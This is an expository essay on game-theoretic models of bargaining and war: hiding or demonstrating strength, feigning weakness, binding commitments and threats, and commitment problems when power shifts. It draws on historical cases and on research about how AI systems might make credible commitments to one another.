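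When there are many slightly different levels of strength, rivals can sort themselves into groups that each mix strong and weak rivals in the right proportions. Each rival proves only that it belongs to its group. A weak rival whose group gets a low offer cannot produce another group's evidence, and if it shows nothing, the challenger assumes the worst about its strength. But this requires evidence for odd claims such as "my chance of winning is either 80% or just under 40%". Most military demonstrations prove only a minimum strength, so they may achieve much less.

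### Hiding a strength and fighting

The most serious obstacle to demonstrating strength in a dispute is that the demonstration can weaken the rival that gives it. During the 1960s, the United States tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines very successfully. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States took years to regain some of its lost ability to track the submarines.

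Suppose a strong rival in the running example has such a capability. If it shows the capability, the challenger can prepare, and the rival's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50%.

| | Rival shows the capability and settles | Rival hides it and fights |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning a fight | 50% | 80% |
| Rival's result | 50 | 60 |
| Challenger's result | 50 | 0 |

If the rival demonstrates its capability, each side has a war value of 30, and an even split of the 40 they save by not fighting gives each 50. The rival can get 60 by hiding the capability and fighting, so it stays silent. The challenger then assumes the rival is weak and offers 40, which the rival refuses.

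Both would have preferred to avoid the fight by settling on 65 for the rival. The challenger would agree to this if it knew about the rival's capability, but once it has seen the capability, it can prepare and no longer needs to concede so much. The rival might show its evidence if the challenger could first bind itself to the terms. The section on verification covers this arrangement.

With even splits and equal losses from fighting, a rival should reveal a capability only if this lowers its chance of winning by less than the losses it would suffer in a fight, both measured in points out of 100. In the running example, it can accept a drop of up to 20 points. Smaller losses from fighting encourage secrecy: if each side would lose only 5 points, a drop of more than 5 would keep the rival silent.

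A challenger that knows rivals hide such capabilities can no longer treat silence as proof of weakness, but its best choice may still be to treat silent rivals as weak. If 30% of silent rivals are strong, offering 40 leaves the challenger with 42 on average, while offering 60, which every rival would accept, leaves it with 40.

### Feigning weakness

A strong rival may go further and imitate a weak one. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains this with a model in which the rival makes a final demand and the challenger, if it refuses, decides whether to spend more on the coming fight. The rival wants to appear strong during bargaining but weak if there is going to be a fight.

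Suppose the challenger can spend 15 on preparations that reduce a strong rival's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, but reduce a weak rival's only from 40% to 35%. The preparations are worth the money if the challenger thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to be strong.

If half of all rivals are strong, Slantchev's equations give an equilibrium in which weak rivals always demand 76, while strong rivals demand 85 one third of the time and 76 otherwise. Exactly 40% of the rivals that demand 76 are strong, and the challenger accepts that demand. The challenger refuses a demand of 85 about 16% of the time and then prepares before fighting. A strong rival expects 76 from either demand, because the higher one risks a fight against a prepared opponent.

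Weak rivals benefit when strong ones imitate them, because the challenger would concede no more than 60 if only weak rivals made the low demand. Slantchev argues that this may put democracies at a disadvantage, since public debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide how willing they are to fight. An irresolute leader who cannot hide this gets worse terms, and a resolute one must run a higher risk of war to be believed, at least 36% instead of 16% in the example.

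Strong rivals feign weakness less often when surprise gives them a greater advantage. If preparations reduced a strong rival's chance of winning to 45% instead of 50%, the challenger would prepare even if it thought the rival had only a one-in-three chance of being strong. Strong rivals could then feign weakness only half the time without causing the challenger to prepare.

In this example the challenger always accepts the low demand, so a strong rival that feigns weakness never fights. When a strong rival would lose little by fighting, it may prefer war to what the low demand would get it. It then makes that demand only if the challenger might refuse and start a fight unprepared.

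Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, American leaders were deciding whether to send their forces into North Korea. They judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, partly because they saw none of the preparations they expected. China had issued warnings through channels the Americans distrusted, and had once even said that it would tolerate South Korean troops crossing into the North. Meanwhile, more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers entered North Korea over mountain roads, hiding from American aircraft by day. In late November, American commanders still estimated that there were at most about 70,000. General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

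Thomas Schelling found this secrecy puzzling, since a conspicuous early deployment might have persuaded the Americans to stop. Slantchev answers that it would also have exposed the Chinese army to air attack and given the Americans a reason to commit more forces. This explains why a government that preferred deterrence might still choose secrecy, but it doesn't prove that China's leaders reasoned this way. Slantchev acknowledges that some historians think China wanted the war, and that by November it may have been unavoidable. When he models both sides' military efforts explicitly, he finds no equilibrium in which a strong rival lures its opponent into fighting, though he suspects this is due to the particular formula he used.

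The model weakens Fey and Ramsay's argument against wars of mutual optimism. An army that has deliberately made its opponent overconfident can attribute the opponent's confidence to its own efforts instead of treating it as a warning.

### A weak side that gains from doubt

Weak rivals can also gain from secrecy if it makes a challenger worry that they might be strong. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a small power that can try to develop advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The small power can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little. Hawks in charge of the big power attack whether or not the small power has the weapons, and doves never attack an unarmed opponent. Opportunists attack if they know the small power is unarmed, but the weapons normally deter them.

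Suppose the big power's leader has a 20% chance of being a hawk, 50% of being an opportunist and 30% of being a dove. The small power loses 100 if it is attacked, or 60 if it has the weapons. A weapons programme costs 8 and succeeds half the time. If the small power's arsenal is secret, assume hawks and the most aggressive opportunists attack, which makes an attack 40% likely.

| | Arsenal always disclosed | Arsenal always secret |
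|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 20% | 40% |
| Expected loss without a weapons programme | 70 | 40 |
| Expected loss with a weapons programme | 49 | 40 |

The small power will try to arm if it has to disclose its arsenal. Under secrecy, its expected loss is the same whether or not it tries to arm, so it can refrain some of the time, and it is better off than under disclosure. Hawks and doves in the big power also benefit because the small power arms less often. Opportunists lose the chance to find out when an attack would be safe, so they benefit only if secrecy reduces arming enough.

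Unravelling would normally lead an armed small power to reveal its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström avoid this by adding a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot judge the leader's intentions. If the big power takes a display of weapons as a sign of a crazy leader, it becomes more likely to attack, so in this equilibrium even a normal leader hides the weapons. There is always another equilibrium in which the small power discloses everything.

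Ambiguity can also lead some opportunists to attack a country they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. For some parameter values in the model, these attacks make the small power worse off under secrecy, even though the big power gains.

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. Baliga and Sjöström cite a report that he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt that the weapons were gone, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. In 2003 the United States invaded anyway, citing weapons that Iraq no longer had. Israel, by contrast, may use ambiguity about its nuclear weapons to deter attacks without provoking sanctions or an arms race.

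A country may also have adversaries that respond to strength in opposite ways. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers one adversary that attacks if the country is weak and another that strikes first if the country is building up its forces. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

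### Proving the effect without revealing the method

Green and Long call capabilities clandestine if they may not work at all once an adversary knows about them. They advise governments to consider whether they could replace a capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the running example, both factors affect how far a rival's chance of winning would fall after a demonstration.

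Whether a state reveals or hides a capability can depend on how easily its rival could counter it and whether the state has alternatives. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could probably have fixed the vulnerabilities cheaply, so the Americans had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It had less reason for secrecy in this case because it had other ways to gather such intelligence and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

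In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long similarly argue that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to signal capabilities they might be able to duplicate, especially when they doubt that the adversary can respond. A state may even want its adversary to respond. Mahnken suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can provoke competitors into spending on defences against a weapon they only partly understand.

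A bare announcement is not credible, so a useful demonstration has to prove what the capability can do without revealing how it works. If such a demonstration lowered a strong rival's chance of winning by only 5 points, the rival would get 75 by showing its strength and settling, compared with 60 by hiding it and fighting. Zero-knowledge proofs, which the section on verification explains, allow this kind of demonstration for some mathematical claims.

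Green and Long think the United States achieved something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology worked while apparently feeding them false information about the details. In 1988 the CIA reported that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This doesn't prove that the deception worked, since the Soviets might have failed to build such a system anyway. Green and Long expect such deceptions to protect a capability only for a time.

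Keeping the method secret also helps less when a rival can guess a countermeasure from the result alone. To prove that it could track Soviet submarines, the United States could have reported the position of one at a moment the Soviets chose. This would not have revealed how the tracking worked, but it would have given the Soviets a reason to make their submarines quieter.

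## Commitments to demands and threats

An agent can gain in a dispute by removing its own option of settling for less, without hiding or proving anything about its strength. Suppose both sides know that the rival in the running example is weak. Both sides prefer any share for the rival between 20 and 60 to a fight, and an even split of the gain from peace would give it 40. Now suppose the rival makes itself unable to accept less than 59, and the challenger learns of this. The challenger can concede 59 and keep 41, or fight for an expected 40, so it concedes even though the rival is no stronger than before.

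The tactic can also lead to a fight. A demand of 61 would have done so, as would the demand of 59 if the challenger had already committed itself to keeping 75. Both mistakes are more likely against an opaque agent, because its war value and earlier commitments are hard to see.

### Giving up the option to yield

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and would accept less than $16,000 if necessary. The buyer's claim that they will pay at most $16,000 is not credible, because paying $17,000 would still be better than losing the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost the buyer $22,000, so they would walk away. The seller does best to accept $16,000.

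This works only if the buyer cannot undo the bet. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Betting with many people would make such a deal harder to arrange.

The seller must also learn of the bet while still free to respond. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the final moment when someone could still prevent a collision. Someone who makes a commitment leaves that chance to the other side. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop gets the right of way only if the other driver notices and can still brake.

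Real negotiators can rarely make a bet like this, but Schelling lists other ways to lose the power to concede. Union leaders can stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted a lower wage. A government can negotiate under a law that can't be changed in time because the legislature won't meet again soon enough. Some parties can use these methods more easily than others. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, while an employer that deals with a single union can't. Publicity strengthens this kind of commitment, so a side that has no public of its own may insist on secret talks.

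### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

An agent that commits to a demand gives up a deal it would otherwise accept. To make a threat, it may have to commit to an action that harms both sides. The indifferent rival in the earlier example made such a commitment when it publicly vowed to defend a province it would rather give up than fight for.

Schelling argues that, because a successful threat is never carried out, a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. He recommends defining the forbidden act precisely, since any room for judgement gives both sides an excuse to avoid the punishment later. Dividing a threat into small steps can also make it easier to believe. A recipient may not believe a donor's threat to end all foreign aid, but the donor can cut a little aid after each misuse of funds and so show that it will continue.

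If a threat fails, both sides would like to cancel it before it does damage, but they may disagree about how, because each way of cancelling leads to a different settlement. The threatening side also cannot prepare an obvious way out beforehand, since the target would see it and discount the threat.

The target of a threat can defend itself by acting before the threat is made, making itself hard to reach, or seeming too stubborn to be moved. Schelling adds that these defences have to be visible before the other side commits itself. A target that stops listening afterwards will suffer the punishment without having prevented the threat.

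### Being committed and being seen to be committed

A secret commitment carries the full risk of a clash but does not influence the other side. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä mentions the automatic system that the Soviet Union presumably built to guarantee nuclear retaliation, and finds it inexplicable that Soviet leaders told outsiders so little about it. An agent that falsely appears committed can influence the other side without that risk, so observers should be wary of apparent commitments.

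Leskelä considers how advanced AI systems might make their commitments visible to one another. A simple automatic device is easy to understand, but it cannot adapt to surprises, and an intelligent owner may have arranged a way around it. A complicated commitment usually takes the other side effort to check. A trading partner has a reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat may prefer not to look. Leskelä therefore expects mutually beneficial commitments to be easier to make credible than threats, except for threats that rely on simple devices. Refusing to look is still risky, because the threatening agent may already have committed itself to the threat.

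Even a willing observer may see the commitment imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a slight chance of misreading the first move is enough to eliminate the advantage of moving first. His example can be read as a dispute in which the rival either binds itself or stays free, and the challenger then yields or holds firm. The payoffs below are from Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with the rival's listed first.

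| | Challenger yields | Challenger holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival binds itself | 5 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Rival stays free | 6 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The rival gets 1 more by staying free than by binding itself, whatever the challenger does. If the challenger cannot observe the rival's choice, the rival stays free, the challenger holds firm, and each gets 4. If the challenger can observe it perfectly, the rival binds itself, the challenger yields, and the rival gets 5.

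Now suppose the challenger receives a report of the rival's choice that is correct 99% of the time. If the challenger is certain that the rival will bind itself, it will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and yield. The rival could then stay free and get 6, so this is not an equilibrium. If the challenger is certain that the rival will stay free, it will dismiss any report of a commitment as an error, so the rival gains nothing by making one. This second case is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning plans that never choose at random.

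Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. Suppose reports are 99% accurate and the rival binds itself 99% of the time. A report that the rival stayed free is then equally likely to be true or false, so the challenger does equally well by yielding or not yielding. If the challenger yields after about 49% of such reports, and always yields after a report of commitment, the rival does equally well by binding itself or staying free. These choices form an equilibrium in which the rival averages about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists in the example as long as reports are at least 75% accurate. At exactly 75%, the rival would still average 4.5.

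For opaque agents, Bagwell's result implies that evidence of commitment can be useless against an observer that is already certain what the other agent will do. Van Damme and Hurkens show that the same evidence can be nearly as effective as perfect observation if the observer has some doubt. Both outcomes are equilibria for the same quality of evidence, so better inspection alone may not make a commitment effective.

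Later studies disagree about which outcome to expect. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, applied many different learning and evolutionary processes to Bagwell's example, and almost all of them allowed the outcome in which commitment brings no advantage. But when Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a similar game for money, with a new partner each round, most first movers were committing themselves by the later rounds. When reports were 99% accurate, 13 of 20 first movers committed themselves in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 90% accuracy, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session at that accuracy, 3 of 11 committed themselves in the first round and 9 in the tenth.

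The second movers tended to believe the reports. They ignored a report of commitment in 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%, about the same rate as second movers who could see the choice perfectly. The first movers learned to rely on this. But the errors in this experiment came from numbered chips drawn from an urn, and everyone knew the odds. In a real dispute, an uncommitted rival would try to produce false reports, so the same trust could hurt the second mover.

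A small cost of observing the first move can damage commitment as much as noise does. A challenger that is sure the rival will bind itself has no reason to pay to check, and a rival that expects no check has no reason to bind itself. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs as if the first move were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, which fits the behaviour of the Berlin students. Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, find that the value also disappears in contests, where each side spends effort to win a prize. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment regains its value when the second mover can choose how precise an observation to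 buy. As with noise, this result relies on an equilibrium in which players choose at random.

### Inferring commitment from conduct

A challenger that cannot inspect a rival's commitment can still watch how long the rival refuses to give in. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model two agents that each have a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that they will never change their demand. A flexible agent can pretend to be stubborn, and it becomes more convincing the longer it holds out. In lecture notes of the same title, Levin (2006) likens the model to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

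Suppose both agents demand 0.6 of a prize worth 1, and delay reduces the value of any settlement at a rate of 0.1 a year. An agent that concedes gets the remaining 0.4. By waiting, it loses value at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04 a year, but it gains an extra 0.2 if the other concedes first. Waiting and conceding are equally good if the other concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2, or 0.2 a year. In general, if the agents demand a1 and a2, and their discount rates are r1 and r2, agent i concedes at the rate

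rj(1 − ai)/(ai + aj − 1).

The formula contains the other agent's discount rate because i has to concede just often enough to keep j willing to wait.

Now suppose the first agent has a 10% chance of being truly stubborn and the second a 1% chance. Flexible agents gradually concede, so an agent that is still holding out looks increasingly likely to be stubborn. At a concession rate of 0.2 per year, the probability that the first agent is stubborn would rise from 10% to 100% in about 11.5 years, while the second agent's would take 23 years to rise from 1% to 100%. But once one agent is certain to be stubborn, a flexible opponent has no reason to keep waiting, so in equilibrium both probabilities must reach 100% at the same time.

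The second agent concedes at the start with probability 0.9, so if it holds out, it is as likely to be stubborn as the first. Of 1,000 such agents, 10 are stubborn and 900 concede at once. Of the 100 that remain, 10 are stubborn, so the probability is now 10% for both sides. A flexible first agent expects a payoff of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a flexible second agent expects 0.4. If both had started at 10%, neither would have conceded at once, and each flexible agent would have expected only 0.4, with the rest lost to delay.

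When two agents have equal demands and discount rates, who concedes at once depends only on the ratio of their probabilities of being stubborn. The second agent would also concede at once with probability 0.9 if the first had a 0.1% chance of being stubborn and the second a 0.01% chance. This is a problem for agents that know little about each other, because few observers could tell such small probabilities apart.

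Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. In that limit, if each side might be stubborn about many different demands, their shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. An agent with a rate of 0.1 would get two thirds of the prize against one with a rate of 0.2. The result does not depend on the exact bargaining procedure as long as both sides can make offers frequently.

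Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory by adding stubborn players to the game. As the theory predicts, some participants imitated them. Others gave in to the stubborn demand from the beginning. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the model predicts. Building a reputation for stubbornness may therefore be more wasteful in practice than in equilibrium.

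### When both sides bind themselves

Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where neither can change an offer once they have signed it. If their letters cross in the post, both may be bound to incompatible demands. Vincent Crawford developed the idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, each side decides whether to attempt a commitment before it knows how hard it will be to back down, and rational bargainers can end up deadlocked.

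The running example shows why the danger of a clash may not stop them. Suppose again that everyone knows the rival is weak, so a fight is worth 40 to the challenger and 20 to the rival. Each side can try to bind itself to a demand that leaves the other with only its war value, which would be 80 for the challenger and 60 for the rival. If neither is bound, they split the gain from peace evenly. The table lists the challenger's result first.

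| | Rival bound | Rival free |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger bound | 40 and 20, after a fight | 80 and 20 |
| Challenger free | 40 and 60 | 60 and 40 |

If the rival is bound, the challenger gets 40 whether it fights or yields. If the rival is free, the challenger gains 20 by being bound. The challenger therefore has nothing to lose by trying to commit, and neither does the rival. If both decide to try at the same moment and each succeeds 90% of the time, they fight 81% of the time. On average the challenger gets 43.8 and the rival 23.8, compared with 60 and 40 if neither could commit.

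Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen proved a general result of this kind in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). If attempting to commit slightly reduces a side's payoff and each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, both sides make the attempt. They then clash with probability q², so more reliable commitments mean more conflict. If attempts never fail, there are also outcomes in which one side commits and takes all the gain, because the other would only lose by making an attempt that is certain to be useless.

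A more moderate commitment gives the rival a reason not to bind itself. Suppose the rival thinks the challenger may have bound itself to demand only 60, which leaves the rival 40. If the rival stays free, it gets 40 whether or not the challenger is bound. If it binds itself to demand 60, it gets 60 if the challenger is free but only 20 if both are bound. The rival should now stay free if it thinks the challenger is more than 50% likely to be bound. The challenger gets this benefit only if the rival expects the moderate demand, and if the challenger were sure that the rival would stay free, it would be tempted to demand 80 instead.

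### The race to commit first

If the first visible commitment wins, each agent has a reason to commit before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger for AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that learns of another's commitment may do best by giving in, so it has a reason to commit before it learns anything. Agents might then make drastic commitments before they have thought much about the consequences.

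*On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002) supports part of this argument with a model of bargaining over a prize of uncertain size. Each side can commit to a demand early or wait until everyone can see the prize's size. When the uncertainty is small, there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one side takes almost everything. Some commitment always occurs, although it may cause negotiations to break down. The division is much more balanced if the sides can commit only to making the first offer.

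But committing early can be unattractive, because the less an agent knows about its rival, the more it can gain by waiting to learn. Suppose 30% of rivals are strong. A challenger that immediately commits to demanding 80 will fight every strong rival and average 56, the same as with the risky offer. If it could learn the rival's strength before committing, it would average 68. If the rival committed first while the challenger was waiting, the challenger would get only its war value, which averages 28. The challenger should wait if the chance of the rival committing first is below 30%.

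Committing quickly also cannot make the other side yield if it does not notice the commitment. The commitments in Schelling's crossed letters would clash however quickly one side signed. Schelling thought recognising the risk of a clash would discourage commitments. In the table above it does not, because each side demands so much that the other loses nothing by clashing. How much the risk discourages an agent depends on how much the other side's demand would leave it.

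Agents can also decide in advance not to reward anyone for committing first. A challenger loses little by refusing the most extreme demands. If a weak rival binds itself to demand 60, the challenger loses nothing by fighting, and if the demand is 55, it loses only 5. A rival that expects such a refusal should not make the commitment. But this policy is itself a commitment, so the rival has to see it before making its own, and two agents that both refuse "unfair" demands may still fight if they disagree about what is fair.

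An agent does not have to choose between a rigid demand and giving in, because it can also make a conditional commitment. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI system, Alice, that will demand everything if it can prove that its opponent, Bob, would eventually accept this. Otherwise, Alice will accept no less than half, and will fight if they disagree. DiGiovanni calls such a rule a program because it can take information about the other agent's rule as an input.

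His model divides an interaction into the time before both agents know which program the other has chosen and the bargaining that follows. In the earlier phase, an agent can commit to restrictions on its program, such as never accepting less than half, before choosing the whole program. It can also think or develop better ways to commit, and it can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.

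Closing a channel makes sense if Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand if he expects this to influence her, but he has less reason to do so if he can see that she won't learn of it. Schelling had made a similar point about negotiators who cannot receive messages. As DiGiovanni notes, the danger is that Bob may also close his channel, in which case both could commit without knowing what the other has done.

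DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. This suits opaque agents meeting for the first time, whose expectations may not match, but it also means that the model does not predict how often they will clash. For simplicity, he assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so the model leaves out noisy observation and hidden strength.

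### Making a clash less destructive

Agents can avoid a clash by making commitments that take effect only together. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) let each agent propose its own next action, see the others' proposals, and then decide whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone commits. This helps agents that want to cooperate but do not trust each other. It gives no advantage to an agent that wants to force a concession, so such an agent would look for another kind of commitment.

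Agents could also make their penalties gradual. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two sides that each insist on 51% of a prize. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. If each starts by taking half, both end up with 47%. Together they lose 6% of the prize, much less than they might lose in a fight.

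Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a more general approach in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the bargaining would otherwise have gone, so the two sides can agree to it without first agreeing on who should win.

Suppose the challenger and the weak rival each send a delegate to bargain. They agree beforehand that if the delegates bind themselves to incompatible demands, the sides will divide the prize instead of fighting, with 60 for the challenger and 40 for the rival. Each side then gets 20 more than it would from a fight. But if the delegates know about the agreement, they have less reason to avoid incompatible demands. Without the agreement, a challenger's delegate facing a bound rival gets 40 whatever it does, but with the agreement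 it can get 60 by binding itself too. The agreement is therefore not safe, because a rival that would have won 60 might end up with 40.

To make it safe, each side must change its delegate's incentives so that the delegates value the peaceful division at only 40 and 20, the same as a fight. They then make the same demands as before, so the only change is that a clash does less damage. In the earlier example, where 81% of negotiations ended in a fight, the averages would rise from 43.8 and 23.8 to 60 and 40.

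It is hard to prove that a delegate really has these incentives. If the challenger secretly told its delegate that a clash was now harmless, the delegate could bargain harder at the rival's expense. Leskelä reports Oesterheld and Conitzer's own warning that the commitment to change a delegate's incentives must already be credible. For AI systems, DiGiovanni suggests training a delegate to have a surrogate goal, a substitute concern that draws threats away from what its owner values. He also suggests separating the part of a system that makes demands from the part that renegotiates after a clash, so that others can check each part.

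In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld study commitments that others can check afterwards. For example, agents might promise never to use certain actions. They might also play a "token game", in which they promise which real actions they will take for each combination of announced moves, then announce their moves, which have no effect of their own. Anyone who saw the announcements and the actions could tell whether the agents had kept their word, without inspecting how they made their decisions.

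Such promises cannot resolve every clash. If the challenger and rival announced their demands in a token game and split the prize 60 to 40 whenever those demands clashed, they would have the same problem as the delegates who knew that a clash was harmless. The token game is safe only if the agents have reason to play it as they would have played the real one. In the third kind of commitment that Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider, each agent credibly reveals what it would have done by default, and the agents agree to act on that. This removes the incentive problem only if the revealed default is genuine, which is hard for an opaque agent to prove.

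The 60 to 40 division works because both sides know the odds of a fight. If one side does not know how strong its rival is, that division could give the rival less than it expects from fighting, and the rival would reject the agreement. DiGiovanni does not expect private information to change the case for safe Pareto improvements much. That may be right if the agents can replace a fight with a harmless simulation that has the same odds, but building a simulation that both trust would require much of the information they are trying to hide.

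## Promises when the balance of power is shifting

Two agents can know each other's power exactly and still fight if the balance between them is about to shift. To avoid a fight, the side growing stronger would have to promise not to exploit its new strength later, but both can see that it will gain by breaking the promise.

Hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually had a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. He adds that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. This cannot happen in the one-period model, where a side that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival always does better by conceding it than by fighting.

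### A fight over two periods

Two sides have a prize of 100 to divide today and another 100 to divide tomorrow. A fight today settles who gets both prizes, and each side loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning a fight today but only a 20% chance tomorrow, and both sides know this.

If the declining side fights today, it expects 70% of 200, less 20, which is 120. The rising side expects 40. The rising side can concede at most all of today's 100. Tomorrow the declining side will expect only 20 − 20 = 0 from war, so the rising side can take everything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining side, less than the 120 it expects from fighting today, so it fights.

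| | Fight today | Peace without a binding promise | Peace with a binding promise of 30 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining side | 120 | 100 | 130 |
| Rising side | 40 | 100 | 70 |

Any binding promise of between 20 and 60 tomorrow would leave both sides better off than fighting. But tomorrow, the rising side would do better to keep everything.

Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because of the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. He thinks this is partly why the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991: it did not fear an Iraqi invasion, but controlling so much oil would have given Iraq great leverage.

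The declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight tomorrow unless it received 30, the rising side would concede, because the remaining 70 is more than the 60 it could expect from fighting. The declining side would then have no need to attack today.

Fear of a rival's growth probably contributed to the First World War. German leaders worried about the growing Russian army, and Russia might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. Fearon argues that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder anyway and Austria would have had to accept it. He doesn't think this caused the war by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

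### How large a shift causes a fight

Fearon's own model has an endless series of periods. The rising side's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 from the next period on. The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now, and cB is the declining side's cost of fighting, measured in periods' worth of the prize. The declining side attacks if

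δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

For patient agents, the right-hand side is very small. With δ = 0.95, the total value of present and future prizes is 20 times that of today's prize. If the declining side would lose 2 of those 20 by fighting, it will attack even if the rising side's chance of winning is only going to increase from 30% to 33%.

So small a shift is enough because Fearon lets the rising side make every demand. The declining side then never gets more than its war value, so it gains nothing from the destruction that peace avoids. Powell works out when a fight is unavoidable even if the rising side concedes as much as it credibly can, which is everything above its own war value. His condition is that the rising side's war value grows, from one period to the next, by more than the amount a fight would waste. Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and the rising side's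 chance of winning goes up by Δ. If the agents are patient enough, they will fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys 10% of what is at stake, a shift in the balance of power of more than 11 percentage points makes war unavoidable. If war destroys 20%, the shift has to be more than 25 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

The two-period example meets Fearon's condition but not Powell's. The rising side could get 60 by fighting tomorrow, so it could credibly leave the declining side up to 40, making peace worth up to 140 to the declining side. If the two sides split tomorrow's gain from peace evenly, the declining side would get exactly 120 in total, the same as it gets by fighting today. But suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by only 5. The declining side would then expect 135 from fighting today, while the rising side could get 75 by fighting tomorrow and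 would leave it at most 25. Peace would be worth at most 125 to the declining side, so it would attack however the two sides bargain.

An advantage to striking first can have the same effect without any economic growth. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize of 100, each would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, and a fight costs each of them 20. Each can then expect 55 from attacking first, so no division of the 100 would deter both. In Powell's terms, a side that keeps talking shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. A smaller advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

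Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example assumes that a fight today settles tomorrow's division. If the loser could recover and reopen the dispute, the declining side might suffer the losses of a war and still face a stronger rival afterwards. The theory therefore fits best where a war would destroy the rival or stop its growth.

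Powell also describes how the expense of keeping peace can give rivals a reason to fight even when power isn't shifting. If each side has to spend 5 a year on arms to deter the other, and a war that ended the rivalry would cost each side 20, then after four years peace has cost as much as the war.

### Why a strong side's threats often fail

A side that is already much stronger also has trouble winning a concession without a fight. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that the target has to believe both that it will suffer if it refuses and that the challenger will show restraint if it agrees. Great strength makes the threat more believable, but it also makes it easier for the challenger to demand more later.

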